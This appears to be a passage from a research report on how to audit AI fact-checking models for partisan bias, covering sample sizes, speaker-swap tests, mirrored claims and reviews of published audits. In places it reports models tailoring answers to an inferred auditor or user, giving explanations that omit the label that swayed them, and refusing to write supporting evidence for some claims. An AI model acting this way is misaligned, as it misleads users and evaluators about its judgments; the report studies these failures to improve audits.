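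Matching too closely can hide bias. Gaebler and Goel describe police who search everyone more readily in neighbourhoods where many minorities live. Comparing searches only within each neighbourhood would not reveal this bias. Likewise, suppose a model is too strict about every claim that immigration raises crime, and nearly all such claims come from one party. Comparing the parties only on those claims will make the model look fair. Matching on broad topics such as immigration is safer, and the evaluator should also report the unmatched gap.

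### How many claims the comparison needs

For two false-alarm rates f₁ and f₂ with average f, the number of true claims needed from each party is approximately:

n = [1.96 × √(2f(1 − f)) + 0.842 × √(f₁(1 − f₁) + f₂(1 − f₂))]² / (f₁ − f₂)²

This gives an 80% chance (the test's power) of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. The same formula works for detection rates, with false claims in place of true ones. The Python library *evalci* (2026) does a similar calculation.

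| Difference to detect | Claims needed from each party |
|---|---|
| False-alarm rates of 5% and 10% | 435 true claims |
| False-alarm rates of 10% and 20% | 199 true claims |
| False-alarm rates of 10% and 12% | about 3,840 true claims |
| Detection rates of 70% and 80% | 294 false claims |

The evaluator would have to check about 545 randomly sampled claims from A and 725 from B to find 435 true ones from each. Finding 294 false ones would take about 1,470 claims from A, because only a fifth of its claims are false. If an audit of 50 claims per party finds no significant gap, that is very weak evidence that no gap exists.

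The formula assumes that the claims are independent, but claims by one speaker tend to resemble one another. If a model misjudges a statistic that one senator often repeats, it will get it wrong every time. *GYROval* (2026), a paper on testing language models' cultural values, gives the standard adjustment, which multiplies the required sample by 1 + ρ(m − 1), where m is the average number of claims per speaker and ρ is the correlation between results for the same speaker's claims. With ten claims per speaker and a modest ρ of 0.1, the sample has to be 1.9 times as large, so the number of true claims needed rises from 435 to about 827.

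For margins of error, *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends clustered standard errors, which treat related questions as partly repeating one another. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, the clustered error was three times the ordinary one. In a political audit, each speaker is a cluster. If the evaluator has formed matched pairs, the calculation should use the difference within each pair and still account for speakers who appear in more than one pair. For d′ and c, the evaluator can redraw whole speakers at random many times, recalculate the gap each time, and see how much it varies.

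These comparisons don't work well with only a few speakers. *GYROval* cites about 50 clusters (here, speakers) as the usual minimum, and reports that with 11 to 20, tests meant to give false positives 5% of the time give them 8% to 12% of the time. One dominant speaker causes similar problems even when there are many speakers. For example, in a test set built from PolitiFact's checks in early 2025, much of a model's result for Republicans would reflect how it handles Donald Trump's statements.

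## Testing whether the speaker's party changes the verdict

Two different claims rarely rest on exactly the same evidence, even when an evaluator matches them carefully. A swap test avoids this problem by giving the model the same claim but changing the speaker, party or source. A changed verdict is open to different interpretations, because a speaker's party can be a real clue to whether a claim is true.

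### The case for counting party as evidence

In the running example, 20% of A's claims and 40% of B's are false. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, tells a judge who knows this to start out more doubtful of B:

odds of falsehood after the evidence = odds before × strength of the evidence

Before considering the evidence, the odds that a claim is false are 200 to 800 (0.25) for A and 400 to 600 (0.67) for B. Evidence that is 9 times as likely to appear if the claim is false as if it is true multiplies these odds by 9. They become 2.25 for A and 6 for B, which are chances of 69% and 86%.

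| Strength of the evidence against the claim | Chance that A's claim is false | Chance that B's claim is false |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no evidence either way) | 20% | 40% |
| 2.5 | 38% | 62% |
| 9 | 69% | 86% |
| 99 | 96% | 98.5% |

A judge who ignores party discards this information and so makes a few more mistakes, as the comparison with the ideal judge's shifting criterion showed. But party matters most when the evidence is weak, and becomes almost irrelevant as the evidence gets strong.

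Whatever the evidence, base rates make the odds that a claim is false 2.67 times as high for B as for A. The evaluator can therefore test whether a model's ratio is larger than that. Suppose a model reads the same documents twice and gives a claim a 60% chance of being false when A makes it and 97% when B does. The odds are 1.5 and 32, a ratio of about 22, which is eight times what the base rates justify. Base rates also can't justify a change of verdict when the evidence is nearly conclusive. The evaluator should average the ratio over many claims, because rounding distorts it at the extremes, where going from 98% to 99% roughly doubles the odds.

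### The case against

A party's average rate of false claims can be far from a particular speaker's rate. In the earlier example, 20 of B's 100 speakers make all 400 of its false claims, but a judge who goes by party still assumes that any claim from the other 80 has a 40% chance of being false. If the judge then sees evidence that is twice as likely when a claim is false, that probability rises to 57%, and the judge calls an honest speaker's claim false. For a claim from A, the same evidence raises the probability to only 33%.

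Judging a speaker's claim partly by their party's average accuracy is what economists call statistical discrimination. Edmund Phelps argued in 1972 that an employer who cannot measure an applicant's ability well may benefit from relying on the average for the applicant's group, and that the group matters less as the measurement improves. An accurate average does not settle whether this is acceptable. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled that the Los Angeles water department could not make women pay more than men into its pension fund. Women do live longer on average, but the Court reasoned that many individual women do not. Critics also argue that judging people this way can be self-fulfilling. If people will doubt a party's politicians anyway, those politicians have less reason to check their facts.

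The comparison between hiring and fact-checking is imperfect. People choose their party, so trusting a claim less because of the speaker's party is less unfair than rating a job applicant lower because of their sex. But a fact-checker, who can usually look up the answer, has less excuse for relying on the group than an employer, who has to predict how an applicant will perform.

A judge who wanted to use party properly would also need a separate base rate for every topic, because Republicans' share of the flagged posts on X was much higher for health than for the economy. Each base rate would depend on labels that could be slanted. And if a model judges claims from party A more leniently, anyone who wants it to accept a falsehood has a reason to attribute the claim to someone from A.

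In *Epistemic Constitutionalism* (2026), the philosopher Michele Loi defends a middle position. When a claim can be checked directly, as a mathematical proof can, it doesn't matter who makes it. But much of what AI models read is testimony they can't check, and then it matters who is speaking and whether the claim goes against their interests. A tobacco executive who admits that smoking is harmful may deserve extra trust. Judging speakers by their party's average accuracy would miss this, because it would count against a member of B even when the claim hurts B.

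Loi also asks models to keep three questions separate: how good the argument is, how credible the source is on the subject, and whether the source really said it. This is good advice for fact-checking, where most claims can be checked. A fact-checker can use the speaker's party to help decide what to look into, but the verdict should not depend on it.

### LIAR and the speaker's record

The well-known LIAR dataset made it easy to try using a speaker's own record, which might seem fairer than using the party's average. *Liar, Liar Pants on Fire* (Wang, 2017) presents the dataset's 12,836 short statements with PolitiFact's ratings, mostly from 2007 to 2016. Each statement comes with the speaker's name, job, home state and party, and a "credit history" that counts the speaker's ratings in every category except True. Mitt Romney's history has 19 ratings of Pants on Fire, 32 of False, 34 of Barely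 True, 58 of Half True and 33 of Mostly True.

The history includes the statement the model has to classify, and Wang warns researchers to subtract it. If they don't, the history of a speaker with only one statement in the data will contain the answer.

In Wang's own experiments, a neural network that read only the statement picked the correct rating out of six 27.0% of the time. Adding every extra field raised this only to 27.4%, and adding the history alone lowered it to 24.1%. *Towards Reliable Misinformation Mitigation* (2023) reports that later researchers improved accuracy much more by using the history, but its own experiments leave out all these fields. One reason to leave out the history is that it depends on which of a speaker's claims PolitiFact chose to check, so those choices, as well as the verdicts, affect any model that relies on it.

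A model can seem to detect false statements when it is using only the speaker's name. In the fact-checks behind *A Revisit of Fake News Dataset with Augmented Fact-checking by ChatGPT* (2023), journalists had rated 317 of 595 statements by Barack Obama true, and 203 of 967 by Donald Trump. If the remaining statements all count as false, a model that calls everything from Trump false and everything from Obama true would catch 73% of the false statements. It would also wrongly flag 203 true statements, 39% of the total, and all 203 would be Trump's.

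More recent systems can take the same shortcut. The prompt in *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (2025) names the "statement originator" beside each claim. An evaluator could run a swap test by changing that name, provided the evidence does not name the original speaker.

### Running a swap test

Kuznetsova, Makhortykh and colleagues (2023), in *In Generative AI we Trust*, ran an early version on ChatGPT and Bing Chat. They credited 25 statements to American officials, Russian officials, social media users from either country, or nobody. On some tasks, the chatbots' performance varied with the topic or the source, but five statements per topic are too few to measure the effect well. A more reliable test goes like this:

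1. Choose claims that mean the same thing whoever makes them. "I voted against the bill" will not do. Recent or obscure claims are best, because the model may remember who made a famous one.
2. Change the attribution and leave the claim alone. In *An Adversarial Benchmark for Fake News Detection Models* (2022), researchers swapped politicians' names inside true statements precisely in order to make them false.
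3. Fix the evidence. Give the model the same documents each time, with the real speaker's name removed, and turn off web search, which would find the original.
4. Write four versions of each prompt: one naming a speaker from A, one naming a speaker from B, one with no speaker, and one with a placebo of the same length that names no party.
5. Keep the wording and position of the label the same in every version.
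6. Run each version several times, always in a new conversation.
7. Count the changes in each direction.

The placebo matters because any extra text can change some verdicts. The text's position can also affect them. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), a study of models that judge the work of AI agents, found that a misleading note moved verdicts about twice as much when it appeared in the opening instructions or the final message as when it appeared in the middle of the record. *Authority Bias in Language Models* (2026) describes how to check for this by keeping the wording fixed and moving the cue from before the question to after the answer options.

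Repeated runs show how often a model's labels change by chance. Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2024), in *Bias in LLMs as Annotators*, had four models label 200 Austrian policy statements on immigration as positive, negative or neutral. They ran every version ten times at the least random setting, and GPT-3.5 Turbo's labels still varied fairly often. Naming a party had a clear effect on top of this noise. Crediting a statement to the Greens made a "positive" label 14 percentage points more likely, and crediting it to the far-right Freedom Party made a "negative" label 17 points more likely. The names of the two centrist parties also affected the models. Ten human coders in an earlier experiment had reacted to the Greens and the Freedom Party, but not to the centrist parties.

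Some of that effect may come from people sensibly using the speaker's party to work out what a statement means. One of the statements calls for "a modern and objective immigration policy", which could mean quite different things from the Greens and from the Freedom Party. A claim about last year's unemployment rate means the same thing whichever party makes it.

The direction of the changes is more informative than their number. Suppose a model changes its verdict on 40 of 400 claims, rating 30 false only when they are attributed to B and 10 false only when they are attributed to A. The lean against B is 20 claims, or 5 percentage points, give or take 3. If the changes had split 21 to 19, the model would be just as unstable but would show no clear lean.

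A model's explanations may not reveal whether the speaker's party changed its verdict, so reading them is not a substitute for testing. In *The Silent Judge* (2025), AI judges preferred answers labelled as human to the same answers labelled as coming from a language model or an unknown source, but their written reasons did not mention the label.

In *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs*, Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu (2026) ran a large swap test. They inserted the names of 984 politicians into sentences that determine the answer regardless of who is named, such as one in which financial disclosures reveal undisclosed business ties. Across sixteen models, they found that the answers penalized right-wing politicians and favored left-wing ones. The tasks involving politicians covered matters such as sentiment and misconduct, so the result does not measure how often the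 models would misjudge a politician's factual claims.

### When the speaker would never have said it

Swapping names sometimes pairs a speaker with a statement that nobody would believe they made, and a model may react to the mismatch instead of the party. Germani and Spitale (2025) ran into this problem in a large study of source labels, *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*. They had four models write 4,800 short statements on 24 contested topics. The same models then gave 192,000 ratings of how far they agreed with the statements, rating each one under ten conditions: with no author, or credited to a person, to someone from China, France or the United States, or to an AI model.

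With no author named, average agreement was above 90% for every pairing of writer and rater. Attributing a statement to "a person from China" lowered agreement in all four models. Agreement fell most in DeepSeek Reasoner, itself a Chinese model, by 6% overall and 24% on international relations. DeepSeek's agreement with one statement supporting Taiwan's independence was 85% when the statement was attributed to "a person" and 0% when it was attributed to "a person from China". Its explanation was that a Chinese person should be expected to support the One-China principle.

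Germani and Spitale call the pattern an anti-Chinese bias, though they attribute it to the models' assumptions about what Chinese people think, not to explicit xenophobia. Loi thinks the evidence points to a narrower explanation, that the models react to authors who say something unexpected. Two other results support that reading. On the war in Gaza, DeepSeek agreed slightly more with statements attributed to Chinese people. And Grok 2's agreement with a statement in favour of universal public healthcare fell from 95% to 0% when it was attributed to "a person from the USA". The study varied the author's nationality rather than party, and it measured agreement rather than verdicts of true or false. But a fact-checking model could make the same mistake, treating doubt about whether someone said a thing as doubt about whether it is true.

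The problem also arises with politicians. In *Sánchez, Feijóo, or Abascal?*, Yeste, Greco and colleagues (2026) removed the names from 1,075 posts by the leaders of Spain's three main parties, then showed each post to personas simulated by a single language model, either anonymously or under each leader's name. On a scale from −1 to +1, naming the Socialist Pedro Sánchez or the conservative Alberto Núñez Feijóo lowered support by 0.10, and naming the radical-right Santiago Abascal lowered it by 0.19. Depending on which of two sets of personas was used, the average drop was 0.07 or 0.09 when the name was the true author's, and 0.15 or 0.23 when the pairing was implausible. The true and implausible pairings involve different posts, so this comparison is only suggestive. At least 46% of the posts were implausible under one name or another, for example because they spoke for the government. An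 evaluator who ignored this could easily mistake the effect of an implausible pairing for partisanship.

One remedy is to have people rate, before the test, how believable each pairing is, and to report the believable ones separately. Another is to name "a member of Party B" instead of a famous politician with known views. The evaluator can also pair each speaker with opposing texts. If a model simply marks down one source, the gap between two sources should be the same on every text. The gap varied in a preregistered experiment that Loi describes. GPT-6 Sol gave a national-security argument about AI policy an average strength of 0.36 when it came from the anti-war group CODEPINK and 0.64 when it came from College Republicans. A civil-rights argument got 0.74 and 0.72 respectively, so a general penalty for CODEPINK cannot explain both results.

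### Prompts that give the test away

Models may also adjust their answers to the person asking. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) gave six models standard political questionnaires. On 500 strongly partisan survey questions, the models' answers were closer to Democrats' than to Republicans' 70–77% of the time. When the person asking claimed to be a conservative Republican, the figure fell to between 14% and 43%. Claiming to be a progressive Democrat had a much smaller effect. When asked who was likely to be asking an ordinary test question, the models named a researcher, pollster or academic 94% of the time.

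These were mostly opinion questions, and a verdict backed by documents should be harder to change. Telling the models that the asker was an academic auditor also made little difference, which could mean that they were already answering as if to an auditor or that their answers don't depend on whether the asker is one. A swap test still has another weakness here, because a user who quotes one of B's senators may look like a supporter of B, and a model that flatters its users could judge the claim more leniently for that reason.

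The evaluator should therefore write prompts that read like ordinary requests, never mention bias, and never show two versions of a claim in the same conversation. A model that can see earlier versions can easily appear consistent. Loi's exploratory audit mostly presented seven attributions in a row, and in eight of its 26 runs the ratings did not change. Varying the user's stated politics independently of the speaker's party also helps separate the two effects.

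### TrustSwap: labels may move the confidence but not the verdict

In September 2026, Su, Yang and Zhang described a swap test called TrustSwap in *Multi-Channel Mitigation of Source-Trust Shortcuts in Fact-Checking RL Agents*. They gave models 1,584 claims from three datasets, with evidence from sources labeled high or low in trustworthiness. They then swapped the "high" and "low" labels without changing any document or source name. Under their rule, the labels may change the model's confidence and its decision to search for more evidence, but the content of the evidence must determine the verdict.

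Confidence and searching changed in the right direction in 49 of 50 comparisons. The verdict often changed too. When the model was at least 70% confident before or after the swap, the labels alone changed 4–23% of verdicts for the Qwen3 models and 16–50% for Veri-R1, a model other researchers had trained for fact-checking.

Most of the changes were to or from "not enough information", but some reversed the verdict. One claim was that mourners had not practised social distancing at the funeral of the civil rights leader John Lewis. A Qwen3 model was 95% confident that the evidence supported this claim. When the label on a Facebook page changed from low to high trust, the same model was 95% confident that the evidence refuted it.

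Stating the rule in the prompt worsened the results in 14 of 15 comparisons, mainly because that prompt also advised against committing to a verdict on low-trust evidence alone. Training on each claim with both sets of labels reduced verdict changes from 8.9% to 7.8% in the smaller Qwen3 model but did not reduce reversals. It had no detectable effect on the larger model.

The rule is debatable for reliability labels. If every source is untrustworthy, "not enough information" may well be the right verdict, which is why Su and colleagues count reversals separately. The rule is easier to defend for party labels, because the speaker's party has no bearing on whether an official record is accurate. An evaluator who adopts it should count against the model any change of verdict and any change in confidence larger than the base rates can explain. This report's stricter definition of ideological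 bias also rules out any change in confidence when the evidence is equally strong.

### Mirrored claims: testing for bias in the content

A model that is too strict about every claim that immigration raises crime will still pass a swap test, because it is equally strict whoever makes the claim. The content of a claim can matter more than the name on it. When Yeste and colleagues showed the Spanish posts with no name, the average response was 0.47 for Sánchez's posts and −0.35 for Abascal's, a difference several times larger than the effect of any name. That difference might reflect political bias, or Abascal's posts might have been harsher.

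Mirrored claims, which favour opposite sides but rest on equally strong evidence, can separate the two. (Developers use similar paired prompts for essays and opinions, as in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026).) For example:

- Violent crime fell by 30% in the five years after the state loosened its gun laws.
- Violent crime fell by 30% in the five years after the state tightened its gun laws.

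The evaluator gives the model the same invented table with both claims, showing violent crime falling 20%, from 500 to 400 offences per 100,000 people. Both claims correctly report a fall but exaggerate its size, so they deserve the same verdict. Neither says that the law caused the fall, so what the model has read about gun control is irrelevant. If they did, the model could reasonably draw on other research, and different verdicts would be harder to interpret.

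The evaluator can then increase the fall shown in the table from 20% to 30% in small steps. If the model stops labeling the "tightened" claim false at 25% but keeps labeling the "loosened" claim false until 29%, it requires stronger evidence for the claim that suits supporters of looser laws.

Real claims never mirror each other this neatly, so the evaluator has to check that the evidence is equally strong:

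1. Replace the political terms with neutral ones, such as "after the state adopted Policy X".
2. Ask equal numbers of A's and B's supporters, who have not seen the originals, to read the evidence and estimate the chance that each claim is false.
3. Keep the pairs with similar estimates, and make sure that the remaining differences do not favour one side across the whole set.
4. Give the model the neutral versions too, and subtract any difference it shows on them.

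Suppose the model gives two original claims a 70% and a 50% chance of being false, and gives their neutral versions 58% and 54%. The gap shrinks from 20 points to 4, so 16 points of the original gap come from the politics and 4 from the evidence.

A single pair is weak evidence. If 50 people rate each claim and their estimates typically vary by 20 points, the difference between the two averages is uncertain by about 8 points. Averaging the difference over 100 pairs with independent errors reduces the uncertainty to less than 1 point.

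The two claims also need the same grammatical form. *Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding* (2026) reports that groups of AI agents drifted towards affirming claims, whether or not they were true. If A claims that a policy works and B claims that it does not, this tendency could look like a preference for A. The researchers detected it by testing minimally negated versions of the claims, and an evaluator can do the same.

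Attributing each mirrored claim once to a speaker from each party shows which kind of bias a model has. The table gives the share of claims that each of three hypothetical models labels false.

| | Stricter on B's speakers | Stricter on claims that favour B | Stricter on unexpected pairings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim favours A, speaker from A | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Claim favours A, speaker from B | 45% | 30% | 45% |
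| Claim favours B, speaker from A | 30% | 45% | 45% |
| Claim favours B, speaker from B | 45% | 45% | 30% |

In ordinary political speech, most speakers make claims that favour their own side. An audit of such speech would find the same 15-point gap for the model stricter on B's speakers and the model stricter on claims favouring B, and no gap for the model that reacts to unexpected pairings of speaker and claim. A swap test that used only claims favouring one party would make that last model look biased against the other.

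## What audits of AI fact-checking have found

Researchers have rarely used swap tests or mirrored claims to audit AI models' factual verdicts. Most published audits either compare verdicts on the two parties' posts without knowing which posts were true, or score a model against trusted labels without breaking the scores down by party. Both designs fail to rule out several of the four possible causes of a verdict gap.

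### Verdicts on posts that X users questioned

The largest audit, *@Grok Is This True?*, covers 1,671,841 requests to Grok and Perplexity. Users tag a bot under a post, usually to ask whether the post is true, and the bot replies in public. Grok is built into X, and Perplexity comes from a rival company. Both bots rated posts from Republican-leaning accounts inaccurate more often. Slanted labels cannot have created this gap directly, because it is measured from the bots' verdicts, but the other three causes could have.

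The choice of posts is the easiest of these to examine. Both Democrats and Republicans were more likely to ask about Republican posts. That would not raise the share of Republican posts rated inaccurate unless users also favored false posts over true ones more strongly when asking about one party's posts than the other's.

Partisans might question their opponents' posts mainly when those posts look outrageous. Suppose the parties are equally truthful, with 20% of each party's posts false. Suppose also that users are four times as likely to question a false post as a true one when it comes from an opponent, but only twice as likely when it comes from their own side. If all the users were Democrats, 50% of the questioned Republican posts and 33% of the questioned Democratic posts would be false. If they were all Republicans, the figures would be reversed. Grok's users were much more likely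 to be Republicans, and Perplexity's were more likely to be Democrats, so this kind of selection should have pushed the two bots' gaps in opposite directions. Both gaps ran the same way. Selection by partisans is therefore unlikely to explain the whole result, although users of both parties could still tend to question Republican posts only when they look outrageous.

The researchers also compared the bots with human fact-checkers on 100 posts. Grok's verdicts matched a fact-checker's 54.5% of the time and Perplexity's 57.7%, while the fact-checkers' verdicts matched one another's 64.0% of the time. Versions of Grok that the researchers accessed through its API came closer to the human rate. Wack and Warren report newer figures from a September 2026 revision of the paper, which covers 1,555,275 requests and uses 188 posts for this comparison. On those posts, Grok-3's verdicts matched a fact-checker's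 57.9% of the time, and the fact-checkers' matched one another's 59.3%.

So Grok-3 disagreed with professionals about as often as professionals disagreed with each other. It could still lean to one side, because these rates don't measure the direction of the disagreements. The sample of 188 posts is also too small to compare errors by party. If the posts divided evenly by party and by truth, there would be 47 true posts from each party, but an evaluator needs about 199 from each to tell a false-alarm rate of 10% from one of 20%.

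Wack and Warren collected 47,899 requests to Grok from January and February 2026. Of the 19,042 posts on which Grok gave a clear verdict, it called 51.4% true. PolitiFact seldom rates claims true, so users' questions are a much better source of true claims that a model might wrongly flag. Wack and Warren did not compare the parties.

Posts that Grok labeled false were about four times as likely to carry a public Community Note as posts it labeled true (7.0% against 1.6%), which gives its verdicts some outside support. But of the 968 posts with a public note, only 55 displayed one before the first request to Grok about the post. For the rest, the note's raters could have read Grok's answer first.

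### What agreement between rival models shows

When two companies' models lean the same way, a quirk of either company is unlikely to be the only cause. Grok's lean is the more surprising of the two. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026) calls Grok the most prominent example of an ideologically configured model, one meant to be "not woke".

PsyPost's *Grok's views mirror other top AI models despite anti-woke branding* describes research in which Grok's justifications closely resembled those of its competitors. Rayner, one of the researchers, had not expected Grok to state so definitely that humans are changing the climate and that creationism is nonsense. Grok therefore provides a less independent second opinion than its branding suggests.

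Models from different companies learn from much of the same public text, and those that search the web can find the same fact-checks. *Do Androids Dream of Corrective Tweets?*, a study presented in April 2026, found that Grok was least accurate when a piece of misinformation first appeared, and that its accuracy improved as experts weighed in. Some of its verdicts may therefore repeat the experts' verdicts. If fact-checkers lean to one side, the models could lean the same way, and their agreement with each other and with the fact-checkers would be weak evidence that the verdicts are accurate.

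Grok and Perplexity gave the same rating to 52.6% of the posts that both rated. On another 13.6%, one rated the claim true and the other rated it false. If the models shared many errors that human fact-checkers don't make, they should agree with each other more often than with the fact-checkers. They did not, although the comparison is rough because the two kinds of agreement were measured on different posts.

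A smaller shared slant is still possible. If both bots wrongly flagged the same 60 of Party B's true claims in the running example, their agreement would rise by at most 3 points.

Wack and Warren sampled 600 of the requests to Grok and asked a Perplexity model to judge the same posts. When the Perplexity model could reach a verdict, it agreed with 84.2% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 79.8% of its "false" ones. If two equally accurate models agree on 80% of true-or-false questions and their errors are independent, each must be right about 89% of the time. If their accuracy is lower than that when measured against labels the evaluator trusts, the models are probably making some of the same mistakes.

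Shared training text does not guarantee a shared bias, however, because companies train their models further in different ways. AlDahoul and Zaki (2026), in *From Leniency to Suspicion*, tested whether models doubt a claim more when the person posting it has a lower-status job. They compared two models built on the same base model, Llama 3.1 70B. Meta's own further training did not create this bias, but an open training recipe called Tülu-3 did. The effect was under one percentage point, but because it came from the further training, an audit of one model may not apply to another, even one with the same base.

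Community Notes may also become a less independent check on AI models. Indicator, a news site, reports that AI wrote about 18% of the notes rated helpful in early January 2026, up from an average of 11% in December 2025. An auditor who uses recent notes as reference labels will be checking AI models partly against notes written by AI.

### True claims that models call false

Several audits report a model's results on true and false claims separately, which at least shows whether it is too inclined to rate claims false in general. An early one, *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2023), tested ChatGPT 3.5 on 40 political headlines. Half were true, and each half was balanced between headlines that favoured Democrats and headlines that favoured Republicans. According to *Beyond AI advice* (2026), which reanalysed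 the data, ChatGPT correctly identified 90% of the false headlines, but called 20% of the true ones false and was unsure about another 65%. The balanced design is good, but 20% of 20 true headlines is only four errors, too few to compare the parties.

Newer models can have the same fault. *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026) includes a test of GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model, on PolitiFact's claims. Depending on the threshold, the model caught 91% or 92% of the false and mostly false claims, but wrongly flagged 34% or 48% of the true and mostly true ones. PolitiFact tends to check claims that sound doubtful, so the model probably flags ordinary true statements less often. The test also included only 201 true or mostly true claims, compared with 1,958 false or mostly false ones.

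A high false-alarm rate also narrows the gap between the parties in a model's verdicts. If a model caught 92% of each party's false claims and wrongly flagged 48% of the true ones, the 20-point difference in the running example would shrink to 9 points. A small gap in that model's verdicts would therefore not show that the parties were almost equally accurate.

Some audits test chatbots only on false claims. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, regularly tests eleven leading chatbots on ten false claims from the news. Its *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) reports that in January 2026 the chatbots repeated the falsehoods more than 28% of the time. The May edition has the same design. A chatbot that called every claim false would get a perfect score, so a developer who relied on the test could make a model reject more claims without making it more accurate.

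He and colleagues tested a stronger model, OpenAI's GPT-5.1, on both kinds of headline. They used it to build two fact-checking bots with web search. They restricted one to left-leaning news outlets and instructed it to reflect a left-leaning ideology. The other had right-leaning outlets and matching instructions. Both had to cite fact-checking sites where possible. In two experiments, 705 Americans used the bots to check political headlines drawn from a set of 132, which contained 33 true and 33 false headlines favourable to each party.

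| | False headlines labelled correctly | True headlines labelled correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning bot | 90–91% | 88–91% |
| Right-leaning bot | 85–91% | 80–86% |

Both bots were right most of the time, and the right-leaning bot did somewhat worse, mainly on true headlines. The researchers changed the sources and the instructions together, so either could have caused the difference. The bots could also answer "unverifiable", so the false-alarm rates are at most 9–12% for the left-leaning bot and 14–20% for the right-leaning one.

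The main results do not separate headlines that favour Democrats from those that favour Republicans. The balanced set would allow this comparison, but with only 33 true headlines on each side, the comparison could reliably detect only a very large difference, such as false-alarm rates of 10% and 40%. The false headlines, and 38% of the true ones, came from fact-checking organisations, which the bots were also supposed to consult. A slant in those organisations' work could affect both the headlines' labels and the bots' answers.

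Still, the experiments show why false alarms deserve as much attention as missed falsehoods. Users' trust in a bot fell by about one point on a five-point scale when it wrongly called a true headline false, but rose by less than half a point when it wrongly called a false headline true.

### Models that look up the answers

In *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, DeVerna and three colleagues compared 15 models' verdicts with PolitiFact's ratings on 6,137 claims. Without outside sources, the standard models scored about 0.1 to 0.3 on F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines precision with the detection rate. The test was hard because it used six ratings instead of two. Web search raised GPT-4o's score by 0.50, but 46% of its answers linked to PolitiFact's own article on the claim, so it was often looking up the rating it was being tested on.

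The researchers then gave the models summaries of PolitiFact's articles, and the best scores reached about 0.90. Each summary included PolitiFact's verdict, and 98% of the time the right summary was among the six supplied. The experiment shows that a model can find and apply a published verdict, which is useful for a fact-checking product, but it doesn't test whether the verdict was fair.

The main results also combine claims by speakers from different parties. The dataset records who made each claim, so an auditor could add the speakers' parties and calculate separate error rates for each party's claims with little extra work. The auditor should rerun the models without the speaker's name or access to the PolitiFact articles. Even then, the results would show only how far the models depart from PolitiFact, not whether the models or PolitiFact are right.

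The study's one political finding is that the search-enabled GPT models tended to cite reliable sites that lean left, even when the researchers excluded PolitiFact. The scores for political leaning were based on who shared each site on Twitter, from −1 (only Democrats) to +1 (only Republicans). An accurate site that Republicans rarely share therefore counts as left-leaning, whatever it publishes. DeVerna and colleagues acknowledge that the pattern could come from the models, the search system, or a link between accuracy and political leaning among the available sources.

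A model can also bias the evidence before it reaches a verdict. *(Fact) Check Your Bias* (2025) tested a system in which Llama 3.1 writes passages for or against a claim. The model refused to write supporting passages for some claims about Donald Trump and COVID-19, but readily wrote passages against claims it would not support. The study did not compare the parties, but it found a problem that a swap test with fixed documents would miss. If the model collects its own evidence, the auditor should also check whether it searches as thoroughly for supporting evidence as for opposing evidence, whichever side a claim favours.

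### Ratings of news outlets

The closest thing to a comparison of false-alarm rates by political side covers news outlets rather than claims. In *Decoding AI Judgment*, Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025) gave Gemini 1.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 405B the homepage text of 2,302 news sites and asked whether each site was reliable. The models flagged 85% to 97% of the sites that NewsGuard rates unreliable, but GPT-4o mini also flagged 33% of the sites that NewsGuard rates reliable.

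To compare political sides, the researchers repeatedly sampled 40 sites for each combination of political leaning and NewsGuard rating. Among sites that NewsGuard rated reliable, all three models rated right-leaning sites unreliable substantially more often than left-leaning or centrist ones. A difference in base rates cannot explain this, because the sites being compared have the same NewsGuard rating.

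The models could reject reliable right-leaning sites more often because NewsGuard's labels are too generous to the right, or because those sites are less clear-cut. Llama and GPT-4o mini classified most sites that Media Bias/Fact Check rates "medium" for credibility as unreliable (66% and 75%), but classified over 90% of high-credibility sites as reliable. Suppose a model wrongly rejects 8% of high-credibility sites and 70% of medium ones, whatever their politics. If 10% of the reliable sites on the left and 40% of those on the right are medium, the model will reject 14% of the reliable left-leaning sites and 33% of the right-leaning ones. The auditor could test this explanation by comparing left- and right-leaning sites with similar credibility scores.

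The models' reasons don't settle the question either. Loru and colleagues asked them to list the words on each homepage that had affected their rating. For unreliable sites, these words often included "trump", "biden" and "deep state", and one model's five most common also included "conservative". Such words may only be typical of the unreliable sites in the sample, or the models may be treating a political identity as a sign of unreliability. An auditor could test this by swapping only the political terms on a homepage.

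*On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) describes research in which models rated left-leaning outlets as more credible and objective. A 2025 study by Kai-Cheng Yang and Filippo Menczer has been cited as evidence that models rate outlets' credibility fairly well. Both findings can be true, since a model can rate most outlets accurately and still favor left-leaning ones when their credibility is unclear.

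### False statements about German parties

Lachenmaier, Sieker and Zarrieß (2025), in *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know*, avoided most of the trouble with labels by asking models what parties stand for. Before the 2024 European elections, German parties had submitted their positions on 38 issues to the Wahl-O-Mat, an official voting-advice tool, so the researchers could check the models' answers against each party's own statements. They then wrote questions that falsely assumed a party's position. In one, they asked whether voters resented that the AfD, a far-right party, did not favour permanent border controls, which the AfD supports.

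GPT-4o rejected the false assumption in 38.1% of its responses and went along with it in 41.4%. It was more likely to reject false statements about the AfD than about other parties, even when its answers to direct questions suggested that it had little information about the AfD's position. The paper calls this a notable political bias, but adds that the model may just be reproducing how people talk about controversial parties.

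The evidence for bias is weak, because rejecting a false statement is the right response. A reader who had misunderstood the AfD's policies would have got better help than one who had misunderstood another party's. The result would suggest bias if GPT-4o also rejected true statements about the AfD more often, but the researchers did not analyse the responses they collected to questions with true assumptions. The AfD's lead was also small when GPT-4o knew the parties' positions well. It corrected 57% of false assumptions about the AfD and 52% of those about Die Linke, a left-wing party.

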